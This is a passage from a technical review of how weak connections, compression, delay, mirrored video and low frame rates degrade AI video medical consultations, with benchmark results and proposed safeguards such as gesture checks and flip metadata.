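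Wu and colleagues therefore built DeViBench, a benchmark of questions that depend on picture quality. An AI model compares each original video with its 200 kbps version and writes questions about details that differ. A question is kept only if a model answers it correctly from the original and wrongly from the 200 kbps version, and another model then confirms the answer. On these questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni, an openly available multimodal model, fell from 73% at 800 kbps to 33% at 400 kbps. For *Artic*, Wu and colleagues enlarged the benchmark to 1,968 questions and tested a different model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. Its accuracy was 39% at 290 kbps and reached 90% only above 3,000 kbps.

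These falls overstate the average harm because the benchmark includes only questions that a bad picture spoils. In the enlarged version, 82% of the questions involve reading text and fewer than 1% concern actions. Small print is a reasonable stand-in for the border of a mole, but with so few questions about actions, the benchmark is almost no guide to a shoulder examination. One result from the same study does seem likely to apply to medical calls. When Google's Gemini Live gave wrong answers about blurred video, the more powerful Gemini 3 Pro made the same errors on the same pictures.

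#### A flat average can mislead

Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, compressed videos at five strengths with H.264, a widely used video format. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B fell only slightly, from 61.1% on the originals to 60.2% at the heaviest compression. However, its answers changed from right to wrong at some strength on about 10% of the questions, and from wrong to right on about 10%, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

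Lee also asked the questions with a black screen in place of the video. One model got 31% right, compared with 58% with the video. Questions whose answers changed under compression were about twice as likely as other questions to be ones that a model answered correctly only with the video. There were only 18 of these compression-sensitive questions, and the odds ratio stated in the paper doesn't match its published counts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

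A case history can reveal the diagnosis without the video. A model that can guess a rotator cuff tear from the patient's history will keep its diagnostic score as the picture gets worse. To measure the effect of a weak connection, a tester has to ask the model about the visible sign itself, such as which way the patient's thumb is pointing.

By contrast, *BLUE* (2026) found that in surveillance video, the amount of data saved by compression had almost no correlation (0.004) with the change in a vision-language model's score. The paper attributes this partly to such models relying more on broad shapes than on fine detail. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that blur harms vision models because they rely on texture. Whether shape or texture matters more probably depends on the model and the question. The correlation also compares different clips, some of which compress more easily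 than others, so it doesn't show how a model's score on one clip changes as that clip's quality falls.

Real calls reduce resolution, frame rate and encoding quality together. Li, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *MoS*, lowered all three and asked a model that processes live video 50 questions. Cutting the bitrate by 58% lowered accuracy by 12%, and cutting it by 75% lowered accuracy by 26%. Lee found a much smaller effect, possibly because only the compression strength changed, though the models and questions also differed.

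*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on over a million compressed still images. Performance dropped sharply below about 0.1 bits per pixel, and larger models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones. A 1.5 Mbps call at 1,280 by 720 has only about 0.05 bits per pixel, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because video compression also saves bits by predicting frames from one another.

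Zhang and colleagues also tested generative codecs, which use an AI model to redraw plausible detail at the receiving end. On a general test of picture understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost an average of 4.5 points with one of these, StableCodec, and 8.0 points with a conventional codec, VTM. StableCodec did worse on a test of reading text, with a loss of 662 points compared with 242 for VTM. A codec that replaces small print with convincing but wrong text could plausibly alter a lesion in the same way, and the image would still look sharp. Medical calls should avoid such codecs until someone has tested them on the relevant clinical signs.

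Compression seems to harm fine judgements long before it is severe enough to harm coarse ones. None of these tests used medical examinations, so a developer still has to measure the bitrate at which a particular clinical sign stops being visible.

### Signals too small for the encoder

In 2017, McDuff and colleagues found that compression weakens the pulse signal in face video before viewers notice any loss of quality. *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* (2024) treats this as one of the first results on the subject. According to *iPhys* (2019), the signal-to-noise ratio falls linearly as the compression factor rises, with both the x264 encoder and its successor, x265.

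Prediction explains much of this. A heartbeat changes the brightness of a well-lit cheek by less than one level, so the encoder finds only a tiny difference between one frame and the next. If it rounds that difference to zero, the receiver copies the cheek unchanged from the previous frame, and the pulse is lost. A slowly spreading flush is more likely to survive, because its difference from the copied skin keeps growing until it is large enough to send, while the pulse rises and falls below that threshold. This account fits later work, also cited in the 2024 paper, which found that compression over time damages the pulse signal more than compression of colour or spatial detail.

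McDuff's survey *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021) notes that compression can affect measurements based on motion less than those based on colour, so it should interfere less with measuring breathing from the movement of the chest. *Evaluation of Video-Based rPPG in Challenging Environments* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which frame rates between 15 and 200 frames a second made no significant difference to the accuracy of the heart rate. *iPhys* reports that a low frame rate does the most harm to measurements of the time between individual beats, so a call might give a fair estimate of the heart rate and still be useless for judging whether the rhythm is regular. Nguyen and colleagues say that packet loss and latency need further study.

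### Coughs, wheezes and pauses

Speech codecs allocate bits to keep words intelligible. Coughs and wheezes are structured differently from speech, so a codec may reproduce them less faithfully at a low bitrate. Liu and colleagues give example settings that let the audio bitrate fall from 24 kbps to 8 kbps. Some research designs compress audio far more. *Sema* describes replacing speech with 50 tokens a second, which takes one sixty-fourth of the usual data. Each token stands for an entry in a catalogue of sounds learned from speech, so a wheeze with no good match in the catalogue could be reproduced as a different sound.

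People who are badly short of breath speak in short phrases with pauses between them, so a dropout that adds a pause can make a healthy person seem breathless. Software that conceals dropouts can cause the opposite error, making a breathless person seem healthy. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (2025) proposes a speech model that predicts lost sound from the packets before it. This should make the words easier to follow, but the most likely continuation of a sentence is more fluent speech, so the model could replace a gasp with words. The receiver can use packet numbers to identify which gaps came from the network, and a developer could pass that information to the medical AI.

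Many programs also save data by sending nothing while the user is silent, and the receiver fills the gap with soft artificial noise. The patient's breathing between sentences is then never sent. Noise suppression can remove a faint wheeze and could also remove a cough, since neither is speech.

These faults are fairly easy to test for. A developer can play recorded coughs, wheezes and breathless speech into ordinary phones, with noise suppression on and then off, and compare the sound that reaches the model with the original recording. Turning suppression off during a breathing check lets wheezes through, but it also lets in background noise, such as a fridge or the neighbours.

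### Network delay and model delay

Two delays add up in every exchange. Network delay is the time pictures and sound spend travelling and waiting in queues and buffers. Model delay is the time the system takes to prepare a reply. In AMIE (Video)'s simulated conversations, the delay averaged 2.6 seconds per turn and was mainly model delay. The simulated patients supplied speech and written descriptions of their movements, so this figure excludes the time needed to send live video from a home.

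In other systems, the network can cause most of the delay. Li, Fan and Zhu found that sending the video accounted for 78% of the total delay over 4G and 45% over wifi. A developer who wants to reduce the delay therefore has to time each stage separately, or may spend months speeding up a model that isn't the main cause.

A weak network can also add far more delay than the packets' travel time. Liu and colleagues measured how long MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that can listen while it speaks, took to react to a user's interruption.

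| Bandwidth | Round-trip time | Jitter | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbps | 20 ms | 0 ms | 0.54 s |
| 10 Mbps | 40 ms | 5 ms | 0.69 s |
| 5 Mbps | 80 ms | 10 ms | 1.20 s |
| 2.5 Mbps | 160 ms | 20 ms | 5.04 s |

The round-trip time was 0.14 seconds longer on the worst connection than on the best, but the reaction time was 4.5 seconds longer. Most of the added reaction time presumably came from data queuing because the connection was too slow. On the worst connection, a patient who cried "stop, that hurts" would hear five more seconds of instructions.

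Delay also disrupts turn-taking in smaller ways. The Talker in AMIE (Video) replies after a pause, so a dropout could make it start while the patient is still speaking. When the reply is slow, the patient may assume the system missed the answer and start repeating it just as the reply begins. Nagda and colleagues report that silences during processing occasionally confused the patient actors.

A delay between sound and picture during a guided movement can produce a wrong finding. Suppose the construction worker raises his arm at 30 degrees a second and says "it hurts there" when it reaches 80 degrees. If the picture reaches the model 1.4 seconds after the sound, the frame that arrives with his words shows the arm at 38 degrees. Ordinary call software usually avoids this by holding the sound back until the matching picture arrives. A system that passes the sound on without waiting for the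 picture has to match the two by their time stamps before it assesses the movement.

Instructions can also allow for delay. "Raise your arm until it hurts, then hold it there for five seconds" gives delayed video time to arrive. "Stop there" doesn't work with a delay of 2.6 seconds, because the arm could move another 78 degrees in that time. Holding still doesn't help with finger tapping, because the examiner has to judge speed and rhythm.

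Liu and colleagues are building Conflux, a system that coordinates the phone, the network and the model server, for instance by processing interruptions first. In a preliminary test, it cut the time before a reply began by 21% on a good connection and by 74% on the worst. The developer needs control over all three parts to coordinate them, which is hard for a company that rents its model or video service.

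### Remedies and their costs

#### A separate still picture

For a rash or a mole, the simplest remedy is to take a full-quality photograph during the call and send it separately. If the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and spans the same 60 cm, the 6 mm lesion is 40 pixels wide. The system has to crop the photograph around the lesion before the model resizes it, or resizing will remove most of the added detail.

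The main drawback of sending a still image is the upload time. *Sema* reports that a full-HD screenshot of about 700 kilobytes takes 1.1 seconds to upload at 5 Mbps. At 1 Mbps, the same file takes 5.6 seconds, and the upload competes with the live video for bandwidth unless the software pauses the video. A still also can't show movement, and the phone applies its usual colour correction and smoothing to it.

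#### More bits for the relevant region

An encoder can also use small rounding steps for one part of the picture and large ones elsewhere. In *Artic*, the model sends the phone a message specifying which region to encode with small steps. This raised accuracy on DeViBench at 290 kbps from 39% to 60%, and reached 90% accuracy with less than a third of the usual bitrate. Since the message takes time to arrive, the model also has to predict where the region will move over the next 1.5 seconds.

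The complete *Artic* system raised the running cost from about 31 to 40 cents a minute, or 27%. This adds 76 cents to a nine-minute consultation, roughly the average length in the AMIE (Video) study. The clinical drawback could be more serious, because while the encoder keeps the shoulder sharp, it blurs the face, where a wince or laboured breathing might appear. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that blurring the rest of the picture leaves the model with an incomplete memory of the scene, and they switch the function on only when the connection can't support enough quality overall.

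*Artic* also stops raising the bitrate when the model reports high confidence. This leaves spare capacity for sudden drops in bandwidth and reduces delay. But if the model were confidently wrong about a blurred rash, the bitrate would stay low and the model would not receive the clearer image that could correct the error.

#### Recording or analysing on the phone

The phone can record a movement at full quality and upload the clip afterwards. A ten-second clip recorded at 4 Mbps contains 40 million bits and takes 40 seconds to send over a 1 Mbps connection. This delay is tolerable if the system asks about the patient's medicines in the meantime, but any correction to the movement comes late. The phone also stores a medical recording that the developer has to protect and then delete.

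Analyzing the video on the phone avoids having to upload it. A program that measures the pulse before compression needs to send only a number. But developers have to validate the program on many different phones, and without the video, nobody can check the reading later.

A large multimodal model doesn't fit on a phone. The one Li, Fan and Zhu tested needs over 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, while a Google Pixel 10 has 12 gigabytes of memory in total. Their system runs a small model near the camera, which describes the scene in words, and sends the text along with whatever video the connection can carry. With the bitrate cut by 91%, accuracy stayed above 41%, compared with 25% for the video alone. The delay is about one second, most of it spent writing the descriptions. Text is also a weak substitute for clear video in an examination. "A man raises his right arm" leaves out the direction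 of the thumb, and if the small model gets the arm wrong, the video may not be clear enough for the large one to detect the mistake.

*Compressing AI Traffic* (2026) describes a compromise in which the phone runs the first part of the model and sends the numerical output, called visual tokens, instead of the video. Accuracy held up over a wide range of compression and collapsed only at extreme levels. However, the phone has to do more computation, its software has to match the model on the server, and a clinician who reviews the case has no video to watch.

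#### Falling back to sound

When the picture fails completely, the call can continue with sound alone at around 32 kbps, and much of a consultation can still be done this way. In Nagda and colleagues' study, the text-only version of AMIE, which received no audio or video, scored 75% on the case-specific checklists, against 83% for AMIE (Video), and its diagnoses were about as accurate. But the actors knew from their scripts what was wrong. A patient with chronic lung disease who never mentions being short of breath would lose the most. A good microphone might still pick up the laboured breathing, but nobody would see that the patient's lips had turned blue.

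## Mirrored views and left-right errors

Unlike a weak connection, a horizontal flip removes no detail from the picture. It reverses the order of the pixel columns, so in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, column 100 moves to column 1,181. Brightness, colour and sharpness stay the same, but the flip changes laterality, meaning which side of the patient's body a sign appears to be on.

A second flip sends column 1,181 back to column 100, so an even number of flips cancels out and an odd number reverses the sides. Rotating the picture 180 degrees also swaps left and right, but anyone would notice the patient's head at the bottom, and a right hand still looks like a right hand. After a flip, the patient is still upright, and the right hand looks like an ordinary left hand.

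### Where flips come from

Most call programs flip the small picture that patients see of themselves, because people are used to mirrors and find it easier to stay in the frame when the image moves the way they do. The program normally sends the unflipped camera picture to the other end, so the mirrored self-view is harmless as long as the AI receives the camera stream. If software captures the picture on the screen instead, for example by recording the window of an existing call program, it may get the flipped self-view.

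Saved selfies can also cause left-right errors. Many phones let users choose whether the front camera saves a selfie as a mirror image or as another person would see it, and photo apps may handle this differently. A patient with a mole on the left cheek could upload a mirrored selfie during an unmirrored call, and the system would then have pictures of the mole on both cheeks. Switching from the front camera to the rear one during a call can also add or remove mirroring.

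Two image flips that cancel each other out can cause left-right errors later. If the phone flips the picture and the developer's capture software flips it back, every test gives the correct side. An update that then removes one of the flips will reverse left and right for every patient at once.

### Three errors with the same symptom

When a model reports the wrong side, a flipped picture is only one possible cause. The model may have reported the viewer's left or right instead of the patient's, since the right arm of a patient facing the camera appears on the left of an unmirrored picture. The patient may also have lifted the wrong arm.

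A flip attaches a correct finding to the wrong side, so the system reports the construction worker's tear in his left shoulder. But if he lifts his healthy left arm for the "empty can" test, the result is normal and the system may miss the tear.

Two of these errors can also cancel each other out. The table shows which side each of two models would output for his injured right shoulder. One model infers the patient's side from the image, and the other outputs the side of the picture where the shoulder appears.

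| View | Model that works out the patient's side | Model that names the side of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera, unflipped | Right | Left |
| Facing the camera, flipped | Left | Right |
| Back to the camera, unflipped | Right | Right |
| Back to the camera, flipped | Left | Left |

A system with both faults names the correct shoulder while the patient faces the camera, but the wrong one when he turns round to show his upper back, where he first said it hurt.

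A flipped picture is internally consistent. If a stroke has weakened the right side of a patient's face and the right arm, both weaknesses appear on the left in the flipped picture. A contradiction appears only when the system compares the picture with something else, such as the patient's words or the medical record.

### Side and location errors in the consultation studies

Nagda and colleagues include laterality in their taxonomy, requiring the system to distinguish the patient's left and right from the viewer's, whatever the patient's position. They rate this as highly feasible over video. In one of their example tests, a patient raises the right hand and asks what it is, and a good answer must name both the body part and the side.

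In the study with patient actors, a clinician who rated AMIE (Video)'s consultations wrote that the patient had moved the left knee instead of the right and that the system had not noted it. Nagda and colleagues list this among missed visual cues and uncorrected mistakes by patients, and do not attribute it to mirroring. The most likely explanation is that the actor moved the wrong knee. AMIE (Video) can't interrupt a movement, but it could have pointed out the mistake in its next turn.

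Shah and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could mistake left-sided abdominal pain for right-sided pain, but the error they observed was AI co-clinician mistaking a gesture at the navel for one at the upper abdomen. They do not attribute this error to mirroring either, and a horizontal flip could not have caused it, because both areas lie on the midline of the body and a flip does not change their height.

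*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) notes that mistakes about location in radiology have contributed to procedures on the wrong side of the body. A mirrored selfie could plausibly lead to the same result if a surgeon later used it to find a mole.

### How well models tell left from right

Early image models were poor at telling left from right. *What's left can't be right* (2023) found no sign that larger versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, were better at it than smaller ones. Newer models do much better with ordinary objects. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), five open multimodal models correctly answered between 72% and 93% of left-right questions about objects in photographs.

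The same study shows where these answers come from. The models divide a picture into small patches and give each patch a code for its row and column. The researchers left every pixel unchanged and reversed only the column codes in the part of the model that processes images. On questions where the original answers had fitted the geometry, this changed 83% to 95% of the left-right answers in the main models, but only 4% to 8% of the up-down answers. The models now mostly answered as if the picture had been flipped. For these models, "left" therefore largely means a low column number. That definition works for a cup beside a plate, but a patient who faces the camera has a left side of their own, and whether the whole picture is mirrored can't be determined from column numbers.

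Taking the other person's viewpoint is a separate step, and models have done badly at it. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters would look to someone viewing it from the opposite side. The vast majority scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors repeated the camera's view. Many models could rotate the characters and reason about what other people know when tested on each separately, but failed when they had to combine the two. A model that made the same mistake with the construction worker would call his right arm his left. Character strings are very different from bodies, though, and models have probably seen many captioned photographs of people raising their right hands, so they may do better with patients.

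#### A bias towards the right hand

*SOMA* (2026) tested 37 models on video from cameras that people wore while doing everyday tasks. On questions about which hand someone used, the models averaged 78.8% accuracy when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3% when it was the left. Five human annotators scored about 90% on both. *SOMA* suggests that the models fall back on "right" when the visual evidence is weak, because most people are right-handed and the training videos reflect this. Video consultations could be harder because the patient faces the camera, whereas these videos were filmed from the wearer's own viewpoint.

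Wolf and colleagues found that models also rely on what is usual when they read medical images. They randomly flipped and rotated 4,878 abdominal CT slices and asked four models yes-or-no questions about the positions of organs, such as whether one was to the left of another. They told the models to answer from the image and not from knowledge of anatomy. All four scored about 50%, which is chance. On the left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time and normal anatomy 75.7% of the time.

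When Wolf and colleagues labelled the organs with letters and asked about the letters without naming the organs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose above 85%. It could see where things were, but the names of the organs led it to answer from memory. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. CT slices also look very different from video of a patient at home, so the results may not apply to video calls.

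Appendicitis usually causes pain in the lower right abdomen. In a mirrored view, the patient seems to point to the lower left, where diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel) is a common cause of pain. A model that relies on the image may therefore pursue the wrong disease. A model that has already identified appendicitis may report pain on the right whatever the image shows. That answer happens to be correct, so it can hide the mirroring, but the model would probably give the same answer for a patient whose pain really was on the left.

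A model can name a side even when the image is blank. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes an older open model, InternVL2-8B, that was shown a blank image and asked which side of the heart border was obscured. It answered that the left border was. This is a single example, and the question invited a choice of side, but medical questions are often worded that way.

### Why more frames do not help

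A made-up example shows how flips and model errors combine. Suppose 5% of video streams are mirrored, and the model otherwise names the side correctly 95% of the time. It gives the correct answer when neither error occurs or when both do:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Accuracy is therefore 90.5%. The second term adds a quarter of a percentage point, from mirrored streams in which a model error cancels the mirroring and gives the correct side.

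If the model judges 25 frames separately and takes a majority vote, the vote removes nearly all of its misreadings, provided they are independent between frames. The answer is then almost always correct on an unmirrored stream but almost always wrong on a mirrored one, because the model reads the reversed picture equally well. Accuracy rises to 95%, the share of streams that are unmirrored, and adding more frames cannot raise it further. The votes on mirrored streams are also nearly unanimous, so a developer who treats agreement between frames as confidence would be very confident in these wrong answers.

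In practice, the gain from voting would be smaller, because a model that confuses the patient's left with the viewer's will tend to do so in every frame.

### Checking for a mirrored stream

#### Recording each flip

The most direct safeguard is to take the video from the camera before any software prepares it for display, and to attach a label recording how many times it has been flipped. If the number is odd, the system flips the picture back, which takes very little computation and loses no detail. Photo files can already record mirroring, since four of the eight values of the standard orientation tag mean that the picture is mirrored.

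Such metadata is reliable only if software handles it correctly. A screenshot loses the original tag, and a filter program between the camera and the call may flip the picture without recording it. Some programs apply the correction but leave the tag in place, so the next program applies it again. A developer can catch many of these faults by holding a printed card in front of each supported phone, comparing it with the image that reaches the model, and repeating the test after every update. This test can't cover filters that patients install themselves.

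#### Detecting flips automatically

Software can also look for signs of mirroring in the picture itself. In *Visual Chirality* (2020), Lin, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to tell ordinary photographs from flipped ones, a task on which random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instagram, resized | 92% |
| Instagram, randomly cropped | 80% |
| Instagram without text, randomly cropped | 74% |
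| General photographs from Flickr, for the three networks above | 55–59% |
| Faces from the same collection as the training photographs | 81% |
| Faces from a different collection | 60% |

Part of the 92% came from invisible traces that cameras and compression leave near the edges, which is why random cropping lowered the score. Text was the strongest visible clue. The networks also used shirt buttons, wristwatches, the way people hold their phones and, for faces, possibly the parting of the hair. Lin and colleagues explain that hands are little help because left and right hands are mirror images and about equally common in photographs.

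These scores are impressive for a task that people find hard, but too low for a detector to serve as the only safety check. If 5% of streams are mirrored and a detector is right 80% of the time on both kinds, it correctly flags 4% of all streams and wrongly flags 19%, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. It could still help decide when to ask the patient for a better test.

#### Held-up text

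The patient can hold a medicine box up to the camera. If the writing appears backwards, the stream is mirrored. This takes a few seconds, and the system often has to ask about medicines anyway.

Writing in the picture can show whether the view is mirrored, but only if it is on a real object in front of the camera. A virtual background or caption may be added after the image is flipped, and its text then reads normally while the patient is still reversed. The system must also check the direction of the letters, because a model that is good at reading may work out a medicine's name from reversed print without reporting that it was reversed. A developer has to test for this with mirrored images of medicine boxes.

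Text in the picture shows whether the picture is flipped, but it doesn't show whether the model confuses the patient's side with the viewer's or whether the patient has lifted the wrong arm.

#### A gesture check

Asking the patient to raise the right hand tests all of these together. In the made-up example, suppose the patient seems to raise the left hand. A mirrored stream read correctly produces this mismatch with a probability of 0.05 × 0.95, and an unmirrored stream read wrongly produces it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05. The two are equal, so the chance that the stream is mirrored is 50%. A second, independent mismatch raises it to

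(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

If the first gesture matches, the chance that the stream is mirrored falls from 5% to about 0.3%, which is quite reassuring. A mismatch shows only that something needs checking.

A second mismatch raises the chance of a mirrored stream to 95% only if the two errors are independent. A patient who mixes up left and right may do so twice, and a model biased towards "right" will repeat its mistake. The bias also makes the first mismatch weaker evidence. With *SOMA*'s average scores, and assuming that every wrong answer names the other hand, seeing a patient seem to raise the left hand when asked for the right increases the chance of a mirrored stream only from 5% to about 10%. After one mismatch, the system should therefore switch to a different kind of test and ask for the medicine box instead of another raised hand.

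A developer might use a specialised hand tracker for this check, but some trackers have trouble when only one hand is visible. *VERA-Hand* (2026) reports that one model, Sapiens2-1B, located the visible hand well but often placed a hand of the opposite side on top of it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction* (2026) found a similar fault on a benchmark in which most clips show one hand handling an object. Five trackers scored between 0.39 and 0.47 for the left hand and at least 0.93 for the right, where 1 means no missed or invented hands. The study's own tracker scored at least 0.98 for both hands, so the weakness is avoidable.

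The gesture also has to suit the patient. Raising his right arm is painful for the construction worker, but wiggling the fingers of his right hand would work just as well. The system should repeat the check if he changes cameras or reconnects from another device. It should also repeat the check when he turns his back, because a system with two errors that cancel each other out when he faces the camera will pass the test from the front.

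#### Asking the patient which side

Spoken confirmation of the side doesn't depend on the picture, so mirroring can't affect it. The system should ask "Which shoulder hurts?" rather than "So it's your left shoulder?", because a worried patient may agree with whichever side is suggested. It should ask before it states what it has seen, and keep the patient's answer separate from its own observation so that any disagreement remains visible.

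Directions that refer to the screen are risky because the usual self-view is mirrored, so the patient's right arm is on the right of the screen but on the left of the camera picture. In *Dr.'s Eye*, Han, Mills and colleagues (2023) worked with six patients to design a video system for medical appointments. One resulting requirement was that patients should always see what the doctor sees. Taken literally, this means an unmirrored self-view, in which patients may move the wrong way when they try to centre themselves. Handling the camera is already difficult. When Han and colleagues gave 18 people a camera separate from the phone, some moved the phone when they meant to move the camera.

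A marker on the body avoids much of this confusion. The construction worker could hold the water bottle in the hand on his painful side. "The arm with the bottle" means the same arm whether or not the picture is mirrored, and the system can detect whether he lifts that arm or the other. He then has to say only once whether that arm is his right or his left. Wolf and colleagues' results with lettered organs offer some support for this, since GPT-4o located marked objects far better when the question left out their anatomical names.

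The safeguards cover different errors.

| Safeguard | Flipped picture | Model confuses the sides | Patient moves the wrong limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip count in the metadata | Corrects it if every stage records its flips | No help | No help |
| Held-up text | Detects it | No help | No help |
| Gesture check | Produces a mismatch | Produces a mismatch | Produces a mismatch if the patient confuses left and right |
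| Open question about the side | Exposes a disagreement with the picture | Exposes a disagreement with the picture | Helps if the system compares the answer with the limb that moves |
| Marker on the painful side | Keeps track of the limb despite the flip | Keeps track of the limb | Shows that the unmarked limb moved |

A sensible order would be to record flips on every call, ask the open question whenever the side matters, and add a gesture or text check before an examination that compares the two sides. If the disagreement persists, the system can still report a painful shoulder without saying which side.

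### Random flips in training

Developers often flip training pictures at random to get more variety from the same data. Lin and colleagues state the assumption behind this as

D(x) = D(T(x))

where T(x) is the flipped version of picture x, and D is how likely a picture is to occur. For a rash, this is close to true. A patch of eczema looks equally plausible either way, and if the model only has to name the disease, the flip leaves the correct answer unchanged.

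Flipping a picture changes the correct answer when that answer includes a side. Suppose a developer tries to prepare a model for mirrored calls by flipping half of the training pictures without changing their captions. A flipped picture of a right arm looks like a left arm but still has the caption "right arm". If both arms are equally common in the data, pictures that look like a left arm now have the caption "left" half the time and "right" the other half. The model therefore learns to ignore the evidence about the side and can do no better than chance at naming it.

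Developers can fix this by swapping "left" and "right" in the caption whenever they flip a picture. This could also reduce the bias towards the right hand, because every right-handed example gains a left-handed copy. Developers must not flip pictures with readable text, which would appear reversed, or pictures of internal organs that normally sit on one side of the body. Even with correct captions, the model will name the wrong side on a mirrored call, because a mirrored right arm and a real left arm can look identical.

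## Sparse video frames and findings reported without evidence

A phone may send 30 pictures a second while the model at the other end receives only one. Outside developers stream sound and video to Gemini models through Google's Live API. Google's *limits and specs* page sets the API's video input at one frame a second and recommends a resolution of 768 by 768 pixels, and its *Send audio and video streams* page gives the same figures. When it runs with Gemini, the third-party toolkit Vision Agents also captures one frame a second and keeps the last ten seconds by default, but developers can change both settings.

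Pictures quickly fill the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. According to Google, a Live API session can last about 15 minutes with sound alone but only about two minutes with video as well, unless the developer has the older material compressed. Two minutes at one frame a second is 120 pictures. At 15 frames a second, 120 pictures would cover only eight seconds. The same service takes in 16,000 audio samples a second, so the sound has no gaps like those between video frames. The model can therefore receive the full sound of a cough but no picture of the grimace that came with it.

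AI co-clinician and AMIE (Video) build on Project Astra, Google's own streaming system, so their frame rates may differ from the public service's. If AMIE (Video) received one frame a second, the five seconds of video its Talker uses would contain about five frames. The Perception Agent's longer window would contain more frames, but still only one per second.

The August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime, the OpenAI voice model in the AI co-clinician study, could not take in continuous video, so Shah and colleagues let it request single frames from the stream. This means it can miss a visible sign because it never requested a frame at the time. If a flushed patient talks only about his stomach, for example, the model may not request a frame showing his face. GPT-Realtime earned 18% of the points for physical examination, compared with 51% for AI co-clinician. Access to frames can't explain the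 whole gap, because AI co-clinician earned only 9% without its Planner.

### Movements that fall between frames

Too few frames can also change the apparent speed of a movement, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a patient's hand trembles exactly five times a second (5 Hz) and the model receives one frame a second. The hand completes five full cycles between frames, so every frame shows it in the same place and it looks still.

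Now suppose the hand trembles at 4.8 Hz and moves 1 cm to either side of its midpoint.

| Time of frame | Cycles completed | Position of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 cm |
| 1 s | 4.8 | −0.95 cm |
| 2 s | 9.6 | −0.59 cm |
| 3 s | 14.4 | +0.59 cm |
| 4 s | 19.2 | +0.95 cm |
| 5 s | 24 | 0 cm |

These pictures look exactly like those of a hand that drifts slowly from side to side once every five seconds. In general, a movement with frequency f, filmed at r frames a second, appears to have the frequency

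|f − k × r|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Here k is 5, and the apparent frequency is |4.8 − 5 × 1| = 0.2 Hz.

To avoid aliasing, the frame rate has to be more than twice the frequency of the movement, so a 5 Hz tremor needs more than ten frames a second. Exactly ten is not enough, because every frame could show the hand at the midpoint of its movement.

Real tremors vary in speed, so a trembling hand would rarely look perfectly still. It would seem to jump between positions, and blur from a long exposure might also suggest movement. But five pictures of a hand in slightly different places could equally show the construction worker shifting his grip on the water bottle.

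Breathing is slower, so the length of the clip usually matters more than the frame rate. At 20 breaths a minute, each breath takes three seconds, so a five-second clip holds fewer than two. A system that counts peaks in the chest movement will find either one or two, and multiplying by 12 gives 12 or 24 breaths a minute. The same patient could therefore get a reading that is normal for an adult at rest or one that is a warning sign. Thirty seconds of video would hold ten breaths and largely remove the problem.

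Aliasing returns when a patient breathes very fast. At one frame a second, any rate above 30 breaths a minute appears slower than it is. A patient who takes 40 breaths a minute, which is an emergency, would appear to take 20. A longer window doesn't help, because the extra frames are still one second apart.

If the construction worker's arm gives way over 0.4 seconds, sampling one frame a second has a 40% chance of catching it in motion. Otherwise the model receives one frame with the arm up and the next with it down, which don't show whether the muscle failed or he lowered the arm deliberately.

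A developer could use the same 30 frames to cover 30 seconds at one frame a second or two seconds at 15 frames a second. Two seconds would hold ten cycles of a 5 Hz tremor with three frames in each, enough to show the rhythm. The system would ask the patient to hold out both hands, then capture a short burst of frames. This works only if the system already has a reason to check for a tremor, since the ordinary one-frame-a-second stream may never show one. For posture, a drooping eyelid or how far the patient can lift an arm, one frame a second is probably enough if the patient holds the position.

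### The automated tests of AMIE (Video)

Nagda and colleagues tested individual skills with 500 short examples. Team members acted out 217 of them, and the other 283 came from videos of real patients on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. In each example, the system receives the first part of a fixed conversation, with an audio or video clip, and gives the next response. In a typical example, a patient suddenly coughs, and the system has to recognise the cough in its reply or its internal reasoning. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the response from 0 to 1 against written criteria. The team ran every example four times for each version of the system.

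The full system averaged 59%, compared with 42% for the Talker alone, mostly because of the Perception Agent. For example, the score for swelling and other visible changes of the abdomen rose from 33% to 88%. The Planner helped more where the system had to reason about a movement, and raised the score for unsteady balance and gait from 32% to 54%.

The lowest scores included 3% for nystagmus (rapid, involuntary eye movements) and 24% for tremor. Aliasing from a low frame rate could explain both scores, but the tests compared combinations of agents and did not vary the frame rate, so they don't show that it was the cause. The eye movements in nystagmus are also very small. If a picture 768 pixels wide spans 60 cm, a 2 mm movement covers fewer than three pixels, and compression could remove it at any frame rate. The model may also have been trained on few labelled examples of either sign.

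Another result suggests that frame rate isn't the whole explanation. The system scored only 29% on emotional state and expressiveness, although a flat or sad expression can last for minutes. It scored higher on unsteady gait, which involves much faster movement.

The scoring adds uncertainty. A score of 24% is not a tremor detection rate, because the criteria can also require a sensible follow-up question. A model drafted the criteria, and clinicians refined them for a random 200 of the 500 examples. Nagda and colleagues caution that the automatic scores vary between runs and are better for comparing versions of a system than for making absolute claims. Some examples were also easier than a real call. If a clip had no natural prompt, the team could add a synthetic voice asking "Doctor, what do you notice?", but a patient at home may not know there is anything to notice.

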